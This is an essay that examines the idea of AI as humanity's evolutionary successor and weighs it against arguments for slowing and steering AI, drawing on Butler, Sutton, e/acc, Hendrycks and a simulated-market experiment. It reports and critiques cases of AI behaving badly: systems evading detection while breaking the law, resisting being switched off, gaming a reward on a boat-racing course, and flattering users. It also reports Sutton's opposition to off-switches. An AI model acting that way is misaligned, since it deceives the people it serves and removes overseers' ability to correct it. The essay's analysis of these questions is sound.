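# AI as humanity's evolutionary successor and the case for governing it

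## What the successor claim says and what governing means

The successor claim is that artificial intelligence is the next stage of evolution and that it will, or should, replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Some technologists hold this view. It matters for policy because it can sound like a reason to leave AI development unregulated, since laws seem too weak to stop evolution.

The idea is much older than computers. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist, made an early statement of it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed as Cellarius. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published it on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared.

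Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He compared the lever, which he took for the ancestor of all machines, with the machinery of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship. Animals and plants had changed slowly by comparison. He proposed to treat machines as a new kingdom of life, with its own species, useless leftover organs and extinctions (he thought watches might one day replace clocks entirely). In his account, usefulness to people played the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humanity.

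Butler expected the machines to treat people well, much as people treat their horses and dogs, because they would need people to build and repair them. They would also be free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. He thought their supremacy was "simply a question of time", and he called for a war against them. Anyone who wished the human species well, he wrote, should destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. He argued that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

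It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant his newspaper letter. He developed its idea in the machine chapters of *Erewhon*, his satirical 1872 novel about a country that had long ago destroyed most of its machines. He told Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he had only been trying to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. The newspaper letter is therefore doubtful evidence of what Butler believed. It is much better evidence that the view of machines that makes some people want to stand aside can also support total refusal. Butler described machines as evolution's next step, superior to people even in morals, and argued from this that people should reject machines entirely.

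### From Butler to Moravec

Later writers disagreed about who the successor would be. The physicist J. D. Bernal expected people to rebuild themselves. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and imagined brains in rigid cylinders, wired to artificial senses and eventually to one another. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, writing from the 1930s on, expected human minds to merge. According to *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* (Steinhart, 2008), he held that evolution continues in technology, and that computers and radio networks were the beginnings of a "super-Brain" that would join those minds. For the roboticist Hans Moravec, the successor was again a machine. His *Mind Children* (1988) distinguishes two inheritances, genes and culture. People already store much of their culture outside their bodies, in libraries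 and computers, and machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can evolve without people, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He called the result a "postbiological" world.

### Three statements in one

People who make the successor claim usually mix together three statements. The first is a description of AI as continuing the process that produced animals and people. The second is a prediction that AI's dominance is inevitable. The third is a value judgement that this dominance would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. This third view is called successionism.

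Anyone can hold one of these claims without the others. Butler's letter contains the description and a kind of prediction, but it ends by openly rejecting the value judgement. Bernal accepted the description but gave his scheme only "about an even chance" of coming true. He opened his book by separating "the future of desire and the future of fate", and complained that human reason had never learnt to keep them apart. The computer scientist Richard Sutton does keep them apart in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, where he calls succession inevitable and treats how to feel about it as a further question.

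Others blur the forecast and the value judgment. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideologies spread, anticipates belief systems that present humanity's replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The first two adjectives are value judgments and the third is a forecast. Mixing them lets advocates answer doubts about whether the outcome is good by saying it is coming anyway, and doubts about whether it is coming by saying how good it would be. These replies are hard to reconcile, since there is little point in urging people to help bring about an event that nobody could prevent.

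Of the three statements, the description of AI as continuing evolution has the least to do with governing, even if it is true. People already interfere with evolution when they breed cattle or vaccinate children, and no one thinks the word "evolution" settles whether they should. Butler's version strengthens this point, perhaps more than he intended, because if machines are selected for their usefulness to people, then people already decide which machines survive, and a law is another way of deciding.

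If AI will dominate whatever people decide, then effort spent on preventing it is wasted. This strong form of the prediction is the inevitability claim, and not every writer who predicts succession makes it. Butler declared that no philosophic mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy, then immediately proposed to stop it, which makes sense only if he meant that machines would win as long as people kept improving them. Bernal wavered. In one chapter he foresaw "very sane reactionaries" who would warn against the change but be carried away by the consequences of what people had already done. In the next he closed by describing the future as a result of human action, and asked whether people would turn away from it. Steinhart, who writes in sympathy with Teilhard, allows only "some degree of probability" that humanity will reach the later stages Teilhard foresaw.

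If it would be good for AI to replace humanity, a government that prevents this does harm, however feasible prevention is. But this value judgement has to apply to the AI that people are likely to build. Someone who would welcome a wise and happy successor has good reason to care whether the actual one would be wise or happy, or have any experiences at all.

### Slowing, steering and refusing

"Governing AI" can mean slowing it, steering it or refusing it, and an argument against one of these may not apply to the others. Slowing a technology means delaying it, as a six-month halt to the training of larger models would. Steering it means changing its form or use, for example through a law requiring that a human operator can always stop an AI agent in the middle of a task. Refusing it means not building it at all, as under a treaty in which every country agreed never to develop superintelligence,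 meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A pause that never ends is also a refusal. The boundaries depend on what counts as "the technology". For example, a ban on AI that chooses military targets would be a refusal of one weapon but a way of steering AI as a whole.

Even in its strong form, the inevitability claim is a direct argument only against refusing the technology. A technology that is sure to arrive may still arrive in ten years or in sixty, and in a better or a worse form. Moravec's forecasts, which he reviews in the preface to his 1998 book, show how much the date can vary. In 1978 he argued that machines with humanlike abilities needed about a million times more computing power, and that a crash programme costing billions of dollars might reach it in as little as ten years, but nobody funded one. In *Mind Children* he expected the same abilities in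 forty years, on a personal computer costing ten thousand dollars, and in 1998 he again said forty years, on a cheaper machine. He stayed confident of the outcome throughout, but the earliest date depended on a spending decision, and people who want to slow a technology try to influence decisions of that kind.

He also had a good deal to say about steering. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, calls intelligent machines, "depending on your point of view", a "worthy successor", and then sets out a programme of regulation for the middle of the twenty-first century:

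- Human voters tax the fully automated companies and live on the proceeds, as a pension that begins ever closer to birth. Robots do not get the vote.
- The law requires every company's controlling AI to have rules built into its character, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but with much of corporate law added. The rules oblige law-abiding companies to act together against outlaws.
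- Antitrust rules make companies that grow too large split up.
- People who want to turn themselves into something far beyond human must give up their legal standing and leave Earth. Superintelligence that improves itself without limit is "too dangerous for Earth" and has to grow in space.

Most of these measures are steering, and the last is a refusal that applies only to Earth. Moravec assumed that voters could keep control of entities far cleverer than themselves because designers could build robots to enjoy serving. But he expected the built-in rules to lose their force in space, where companies would alter themselves with no voters to direct them. His long-run forecast a year later was bleaker for people. According to Elon University's summary of a 1995 interview in *Wired*, he predicted that machine intelligence would shrink to subatomic size, "gently eliminating humans" while remembering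 them kindly. The regulations would therefore give humanity a long retirement but not guarantee that it would last. Even so, Moravec, one of the best-known believers in succession, saw no conflict between expecting it and wanting taxes, design rules and a ban.

### Technological determinism

The prediction often rests on a more general theory, technological determinism. According to EBSCO's reference article *Technological determinism*, this theory holds that technology develops along its own path, outside the influence of any particular society, and that society then reshapes itself to fit. The inevitability claim is narrower, since it concerns one technology at a time. Someone can believe that AI is unstoppable because rival countries are racing to build it, without having a view on whether the bicycle was bound to appear.

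The main academic critics of determinism work in science and technology studies, a field that examines how scientific knowledge, technical systems and society affect one another. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field's roots to the interwar years and the start of the Cold War. Many researchers in the field hold that groups, money, law and use determine which designs survive, a position known as the social shaping of technology.

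Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, follows the political scientist Bruce Bimber in distinguishing two versions of technological determinism. In the law-like version, technology drives social change in predictable ways, almost as a force of nature. Dotson doubts that many scholars have ever believed this. In the version Bimber called normative, technology develops on its own because societies leave inventors, businesses and markets to sort good technologies from bad, and never make that a political decision. Someone who accepts the normative version can agree that AI development looks unstoppable today and still think that a legislature could change that.

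Dotson also describes determinism as a habit of mind. People with this habit move from "can" to "ought" and conclude that society should make room for whatever engineers can build. They see the remaining task as preparing the ground for "the next stage of technological evolution", and they think people who fail to adapt have failed to modernise. The evolutionary language reinforces this view because it describes a process that has stages but no decision-makers. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, from Technology and Society, finds something similar in current talk about AI, where people are supposed to adapt their behaviour to the machines and can at most put up "guardrails" against excesses. People who talk this way keep a little steering and drop the other two options without discussing them.

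### Two questions

The successor claim therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the claim, if true, gives anyone a reason not to govern AI. The second is whether believing the claim, true or not, makes people and governments less willing to govern AI.

Argument can go a long way towards answering the first question, which depends on what follows from each of the three statements and on whether the prediction is right. Whether it is right is partly a historical question about whether people have ever stopped or redirected a technology that looked unstoppable. The second question is about psychology and politics, and only evidence on what people think and what governments do can answer it. Dotson expects the answer to be yes, because citizens and officials who think technology follows its own logic see adaptation as the proper job of government. On this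 account, technologies then go ungoverned, which makes the belief look correct. Dotson's main example is American farming in the mid-twentieth century, where the word "agribusiness" made centralised industrial agriculture seem like the next necessary stage and helped officials to justify policies that favoured it. This history is plausible, but the officials may have wanted industrial farming for other reasons and only afterwards described it as necessary, in which case the belief influenced policy less than it appears to have.

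The answers can also differ, since a bad argument may persuade many people and a sound one may not. Butler's letter already contains both reactions to the same forecast. He called on his readers to fight, but suspected they would say it was impossible, which he took as a sign that they were "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage.

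## The case for letting AI succeed humanity

Butler may have been joking when he predicted the rule of machines, but Richard Sutton is serious. Sutton helped to invent reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. In September 2025 he told Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" was inevitable, and he gave an argument in four steps:

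1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, and none of them is silly. But each needs more to be true than Sutton says.

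The first step describes the world correctly. But the argument also requires that nothing short of a world authority or a global consensus could hold AI back. Sutton gives no reason to think so, and whether it is true depends largely on how rivalry between states and between companies works in practice.

The second step assumes that people can figure out intelligence and that research will go on long enough for them to do so. Sutton sets no deadline, so a decade of slow progress would not count against his forecast. The forecast could also hold even if research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, failed entirely. In the same interview he said that these models start "in the wrong place", because they learn from what people have written and not from the consequences of their own actions.

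The third step holds only if there is no natural ceiling near the human level and people don't decide to stop there. A ceiling seems unlikely. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis, points out that a digital mind could copy itself with almost no effort, try out a change on one copy and keep the original as a backup, which nobody can do with a brain. But people could still decide to stop, for example through a treaty against superintelligence, and Sutton relies on his first step again to rule that out.

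The fourth step is more convincing for large gaps in intelligence than for small ones. People dominate chimpanzees, but among people intelligence is only loosely linked to power, and physicists generally take orders from politicians. The step also depends on whose goals an AI pursues. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and resources help with almost any goal. But if an AI pursues its owner's goals, the resources go to the owner, as they do in Moravec's scheme of taxed robot companies. So the step holds only if AIs have goals of their own or people stop enforcing theirs.

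Sutton's conclusion also covers more than the word "succession" suggests. His prediction would be fulfilled by a world run by people with brain implants or by a world with no people in it. He agrees that the possible outcomes include good and bad ones, so even someone who accepts all four steps still has reason to steer towards a good one.

### From forecast to attitude

After making his forecast, Sutton encouraged people to "think positively" about it. One fairly modest reason he gave is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and success would be a triumph for science and the humanities.

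Sutton's larger reason depends on taking the point of view of the universe instead of the human one. He counts four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have a child. Designers would understand a designed mind, so they could change it in new ways and at new speeds, and it could design others. Sutton thinks people "should be proud" of starting this transition. Moravec had appealed to the same emotion in 1987, when he wrote of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*).

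Today's AI doesn't fit this story well. Developers train large neural networks and then study them to find out what they have made, so they are more like the parents in Sutton's account than the designers. Patel raised a version of this worry when he spoke of power passing very fast to "entities we don't fully understand". If the fourth stage is an achievement because people understand what they make, that looks like a reason to wait until they do.

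Sutton said people can regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or say "they're not us" and feel horrified. He called this "our choice", though he found it odd that anyone could choose a feeling people hold so strongly. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to accept a successor, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over events anyway, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel responded that someone in Russia before the revolution who thought the tsar was failing would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Dissatisfaction with the present supports change only when the change is likely to be an improvement, and Sutton did not try to show that AI succession would be one.

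He spoke instead about the limits of human control. People should try to make the future good, he said, but should not feel that being here first entitles them to it, and they do better to work on their own lives and families. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one person wants, because others will want something else and this will lead to conflict.

This is a reasonable warning against fanatics, but it applies to AI developers at least as much as to regulators. A company that builds superintelligence also settles the future for everyone else, and it consults fewer people first than a legislature does. Sutton came close to conceding this a few minutes later, after Patel suggested giving AIs sound values as parents do with their children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to give, but he added that change should be "voluntary rather than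 imposed on people" and called this a very important point. It is hard to see how billions of people could decline a change of this size without laws or institutions. The wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, since a change that will happen whatever people say is not voluntary.

Sutton has said more bluntly elsewhere that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people "should not resist" succession, as quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In 2025 the author David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay on people Price called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out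 humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He thought humanity's end would be acceptable on the condition that people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

The comparison with children is his best argument against an off-switch, and it would be a strong one if AIs turned out to have experiences and interests. But it supports much less freedom for AI than he suggests. Societies send children to school, keep them from driving and voting for years, and hold them to the law once they grow up. AIs also differ from children in that a company can make a million copies of one and sell them.

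### Effective accelerationism

Sutton's case rests on how people and power behave, while supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) claim support from physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a chip company, promoted e/acc online under the name Beff Jezos. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe.

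Verdon and a pseudonymous co-author set out the theory in a 2022 newsletter post, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue, roughly, that living things and economies last by capturing usable energy and giving it off as heat. Matter that does more of this is more likely to persist and spread, so the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. In their view, intelligence is the best tool yet for finding energy, and it doesn't matter what the intelligence is made of. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life, so e/acc belongs among the arguments for succession. Many people who adopted the label, however, seem to have wanted little more than faster technology.

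The physics behind the second sentence of that argument is real, but it shows less than Verdon needs. It comes from fluctuation theorems, which relate the probability of a process to the probability of the same process running backwards. The biophysicist Jeremy England used them in 2013 to derive a limit on self-replication. In simplified form:

entropy produced ≥ k × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a change, q is the probability of its exact reversal, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. A bacterium is enormously more likely to divide than two bacteria are to merge back into one with all their chemistry in reverse. So p/q is huge, and division must give off at least a certain amount of heat and disorder. The inequality sets such a minimum for any change that is hard to undo. The e/acc argument requires that changes with a higher minimum happen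 more often, but this doesn't follow from the inequality.

England did propose something closer to it, called dissipative adaptation. He suggested that matter driven by an outside source of energy may tend to settle into arrangements that absorb that energy well, and he and his colleagues found such behaviour in simulations of simple systems. But where a system ends up also depends on how easily it can reach an arrangement, and some driven systems settle into states that absorb unusually little energy. Physicists dispute how general the tendency is even for molecules, and nobody has derived a law about civilisations from it.

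There is a further gap between using energy and being intelligent. A forest fire releases in hours the energy that trees took decades to store, and nobody would call it a step up from the forest. And the laws of thermodynamics would hold just as well in a world that banned superintelligence as in a world that built it, so a ban would not defy physics. (Whether anyone ought to follow a tendency of nature, supposing there were one, is a separate matter.)

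Verdon's main fear about regulation is that it will concentrate power. In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman in December 2023, he argued that rules made in the name of safety would let governments and a few large companies control AI. He also argued that developers already have a reason to make AI reliable, because nobody wants to buy a product that behaves erratically. These are familiar economic arguments that may be right for some rules and wrong for others, and thermodynamics does not help to tell which. They also imply that governments can slow AI down, regardless of any thermodynamic tendency in its favour.

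The investor Marc Andreessen shares the hostility to regulation but does not obviously want AI to succeed humanity. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 names Beff Jezos as one of its patron saints. Wright reports that it also counts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle, which treats a new technology as potentially dangerous until someone shows otherwise, among the enemies of progress. Andreessen opposes most of what a believer in succession might oppose, but he does so for the sake of people, and in the future he describes, humanity is master of the cosmos.

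### Page, Musk and Davis

The best-known argument about succession took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page said that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The physicist Max Tegmark recalled this in his book *Life 3.0*, and Landymore repeats it from Price's essay. Tegmark writes that Page also called Musk a "specieist", someone who treats life as inferior because it is silicon-based. Because these quotes come from another guest's memory, they are weak evidence of what Page believes now. Teslo (2026) says in *Handing over humanity* that Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight Page's view, but according to the Arena Magazine essay, Musk had an earlier motive. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, told him that a hostile superintelligence could follow human colonists to Mars.

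Musk's position, or at least his tone, has shifted. In 2014 he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. In April 2025 he repeated the thought without the word "hope". On 5 October 2026 he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres reproduces this last post and some reactions to it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly.

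They may be right, but Musk's post is a single sentence, and it does not say what should happen to people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk had recast his old warning while still stressing the risks of AI. Musk is also an odd example of someone who wants government to stand aside, because only weeks before the post, according to Wright, he endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for the leading laboratories to slow down.

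Davis gives the fullest defence of Musk's metaphor. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes. In her account, carbon chemistry can organise itself into life but silicon chips need a builder, so analogue minds had to come before digital ones, with humans as the intermediary. She argues that this gives human life a purpose in the same way that a finch's beak has one, without needing a designer.

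The beak comparison is weaker than it looks. Biologists say a beak is for cracking nuts because finches whose beaks cracked nuts well left more offspring. No human ancestor left more offspring by building superintelligence, so natural selection cannot have made people for that. At most it made them clever, and building superintelligence turned out to be one of many uses for that cleverness.

Davis knows that a purpose is not enough. She recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which humanity learns that aliens bred it for food, a purpose nobody would embrace. The successor therefore has to be good, and she treats whether it will be as a bet. She reasons that if some things really matter, that fact is part of the universe and AIs should be able to discover it as well as humans can, and that if nothing matters, people lose nothing when an AI destroys all they care about.

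Both halves of the bet are open to doubt. A mind might recognise what is good and not care about it, as some intelligent people do. Value might also depend on the beings who value things and still be real. Friendship may matter only because creatures like us exist to have friends, but its disappearance would still be a real loss. Davis presents her view as a hope and admits that she does not know what will happen.

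Her stronger argument against governing AI is that even with a perfect plan, people can probably do nothing "to ensure" that superintelligence goes well for them. That may be true, but few laws ensure what they aim at. Seat-belt laws, for example, are worth having because they improve the odds of survival, even though they don't ensure it.

### People who want replacement and people who expect it

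Davis welcomes succession, but many people who talk in similar terms do not. Teslo describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point", and he saw no other option after that. His greatest fear was that everyone might die. He believes superintelligence is inevitable but rejects successionism, and reports that simply count believers in an AI future would group him with Davis.

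His expectation resembles what people in San Francisco call handover, which means deliberately giving AI the final say over humanity's future while people are still alive. Teslo found this idea much more common there than the wish for extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a version of it. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, with goals that matched what they want from it, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. His support depends on that condition, so he wants to give scientists the time and resources to solve alignment first. According to Torres, he objects to a permanent ban because it would leave civilisation in lasting childhood or "an early grave". He therefore wants people to slow and steer AI, rather than stand aside or refuse it.

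Few people seem to want AI to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writes that they see AI as humanity's "rightful heir". They think AIs could become morally superior to people, so it would be wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values, and some would accept human extinction. This goes further than the inevitability claim, because it is an argument against steering AI as well as against refusing it. Samuel's article opens with a protest from Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Those who want replacement also disagree with each other about policy. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, for example, wants AI to be a "worthy successor" but has proposed ways to govern its development.

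Nobody quoted so far has counted the successionists. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who knows many AI researchers, told Price that they are few but hold "stations of great influence". Teslo also thinks the view is uncommon, but has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Lanier and Teslo are both well placed to observe, but they are giving impressions, and both dislike the idea. Landymore adds that Sutton, the idea's most distinguished advocate, does not run a large technology company or design its models.

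Torres thinks such counts measure the wrong thing. Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the label covers only people who want new, autonomous AIs to displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island", and so obscures a larger group who want humans to become digital beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many of this larger group dislike AI successionism because they want to be the successors themselves. Torres places Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in this group. He has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and he has signed up with a company that plans to preserve and digitise brains. Peter Thiel, another prominent investor, seems to fit too. In a 2025 interview that Wright recounts, Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and began talking about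 changing people's hearts, minds and "whole body".

Torres then distinguishes a coexistence view, on which digital posthumans would live alongside ordinary people, from a replacement view, on which they would take over entirely. Torres considers coexistence implausible because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted, so ordinary people would not last long.

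The first distinction is a good one, and Sutton's forecast supports it, since "augmented humans" are one of his two kinds of successor. The claim that coexistence would collapse is weaker, because it assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. Their values might depend a good deal on who became posthuman and under what rules. Torres also tends to treat people who want something that might lead to extinction as if they wanted extinction, and calls Altman and Amodei "pro-extinctionists" partly on this basis. In the passage Torres quotes, Amodei says only that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and adds that they carry risks.

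The difference between the two groups matters for governing AI. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind needs a superintelligence that does what people want, so they have a selfish reason to support safety rules that a pure successionist would reject. But a treaty that banned only autonomous superintelligence would still let that person become far more powerful than their neighbours, who might want a say in that too.

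## The case that evolution makes governing more urgent

Sutton and Verdon both see AI as the latest stage of a very long process and want people to stop trying to hold it back. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, accepts much of their picture but draws the opposite conclusion. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI if people leave it alone and will probably make it selfish, so people should intervene.

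Natural selection does not need genes. Hendrycks takes his definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, according to whom selection happens in any population that meets three conditions:

- Variation: the members differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later members resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this retention, because an AI can pass on its traits without having offspring.
- Differing success: some variants spread faster than others.

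AI products meet all three conditions. Companies adapt their models to different jobs, developers build new models from the code, data and designs of old ones, and customers keep some products and drop others. Hendrycks points out that web browsers meet the conditions too. Internet Explorer fell out of use, Chrome spread, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. That did little harm, so the case for alarm can't rest on the three conditions alone and also depends on what kind of AI would win.

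Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He imagines one company giving its AI the rule "don't break the law" and another giving its AI the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI can do everything the first can and a little more, so it earns more whenever a crime would pay and go unnoticed. Rivals then copy it, and after enough rounds of copying most AIs are willing to break the law, though nobody wanted a criminal AI. How fast this happens depends on how often crime pays, which depends on the police, the courts and the size of the fines. In the same way, an AI that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

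Hendrycks doubts that the usual ways evolution produces kindness would make AIs kind to people. Animals trade favours when each has something to offer, but a far more capable AI would have little to gain from people. Animals also make sacrifices for their relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives would be other AIs.

Hendrycks also answers Page and Sutton directly, arguing that they confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave people a craving for sugar and fat and a tendency to distrust strangers, and it locks animals into arms races of claws and armour that often leave neither side better off. AIs stuck in such races might suffer too, so unrestrained evolution could harm even humanity's supposed successors. Someone who wants intelligence to fill the universe also has little reason to hurry. Hendrycks estimates that slowing down would mean losing, at worst, "a few colonized galaxies per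 year". Billions of galaxies are within reach in principle, so a year's delay would be worth it even if it raised the chance of a good future by only one in ten million. This argument holds only if the delay makes AI safer, which it might not if careful developers waited while careless ones carried on.

Hendrycks proposes several layers of safeguards. Developers can train AIs on better objectives, but AIs are good at finding loopholes. One that earned points for hitting targets on a boat-racing course learned to circle the same three targets and never finished the race. Developers can also build something like a conscience into an AI and inspect its plans. Institutions, including human regulators and coalitions of AIs that restrain selfish ones, can catch some of the failures these measures miss. He thinks every layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but hopes that the holes will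 be in different places. He also allows that enough global coordination could remove competition and most of the selection it drives.

### How a rule changes the outcome

An example with invented numbers shows what a law can do here. Suppose that 10% of AI systems are heedless, meaning that they cut corners on safety, and the other 90% are careful. Heedless systems make more money, so their number grows by half each round, where a round is however long companies take to copy what worked. The number of careful systems stays the same. After n rounds the heedless share is:

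0.1 × 1.5ⁿ / (0.1 × 1.5ⁿ + 0.9)

Heedless systems make up 46% of the total after five rounds and 56% after six, although no careful system has disappeared or become worse.

Now suppose a law makes heedlessness expensive through inspections and fines, so that the number of heedless systems is multiplied by 0.9 each round instead of 1.5. Their share then falls to about 6% after six rounds. Lewontin's conditions still hold, but selection now works against heedless systems. Fitness depends on the environment, which for an AI company includes the law.

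By the same arithmetic, anyone who believes in selection should want the law early. If the government waits six rounds to pass it, the heedless share takes about 23 more rounds to fall back to 10%. A weak law can delay a heedless majority without preventing it. If the law cut the growth rate only to 1.2, the majority would arrive in the thirteenth round instead of the sixth.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment of this kind with real models. They put twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated market and paid each one 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with an altered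 copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Agents in both markets began by answering about 37% of the questions correctly. By round 25, accuracy averaged 94% in the first market and 10% in the second, over ten runs of each.

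The collapse happened because models do long sums better when they write out the working, but writing it out bankrupted the agents. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and, having started with 1,000, went bankrupt in the fifth. The surviving prompts told agents to skip the working, and one of them began "You are a silent calculator". The researchers never told the agents how the market paid, so no agent was cheating or even trying to save money.

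The experiment supports the claim that rules decide which AIs flourish, since the same agents produced opposite populations under two rules. It should also worry regulators, because charging for words led to wrong answers, although that was not its purpose. A rule that rewards one trait can also spread another that nobody was watching. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this link between traits because they already knew about it, but links in real products may be much harder to foresee. When they removed agents at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%. The change was not statistically significant, but it means that some of the rise to 94% may have come from prompts becoming more detailed as they were rewritten. The fall to 10% was in the opposite direction to that drift.

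### Bred or wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the main objection to Hendrycks. They argue that he shows only that AI will undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold for selection in the wild. They point to dogs and cattle, which also meet Lewontin's conditions but are mostly gentler than their wild ancestors. Wild animals breed if they survive and find a mate, and this tends to produce selfishness. Domestic animals breed if their owners let them, so they develop the traits their owners want. People have generally killed dogs that attacked them or prevented those dogs from breeding.

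Their test is who controls reproduction. At the moment people decide which models to train, release and withdraw, and they have reasons to weed out the deceitful ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, concluding that people need not fear AIs that want to enslave or exterminate them, because selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive and even sycophantic. But sycophancy is a poor example for the optimists, because a model that flatters its users keeps them as customers while working against their interests. Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits that would help an AI to spread.

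Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AIs for killing while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks about the danger of AIs that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says governments should probably ban self-replicating agents outright. The objection is therefore about how close the danger is, and it does not support those who want government to stay out. An AI stays domesticated only while somebody controls which AIs reproduce, and laws are one way of keeping that control.

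The reply to the objection is that competition weakens the breeder's control. A dog breeder who gives up a vicious but profitable line loses some money. A company that withdraws a profitable AI may lose its market to a rival, and an army that withdraws a useful one may fear losing a war, though how far rivalry between states constrains them is a separate question. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed a version of this reply in a 2026 paper. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

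They think AI is moving from one towards the other because so many people now do the selecting. According to the passages Boudry quotes, a developer may select for docility, but platforms then select for engagement, attackers for offensive ability, and markets for speed over safety. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced dog breeds, and that an addictive AI would serve someone's purposes, as a cigarette does.

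This may justify the word "domesticated", but it matters little for policy, since governments regulate cigarettes heavily. The argument also overstates how much breeders get what they want. Bulldog breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled every agent's reproduction and still bred a population that gave useless answers.

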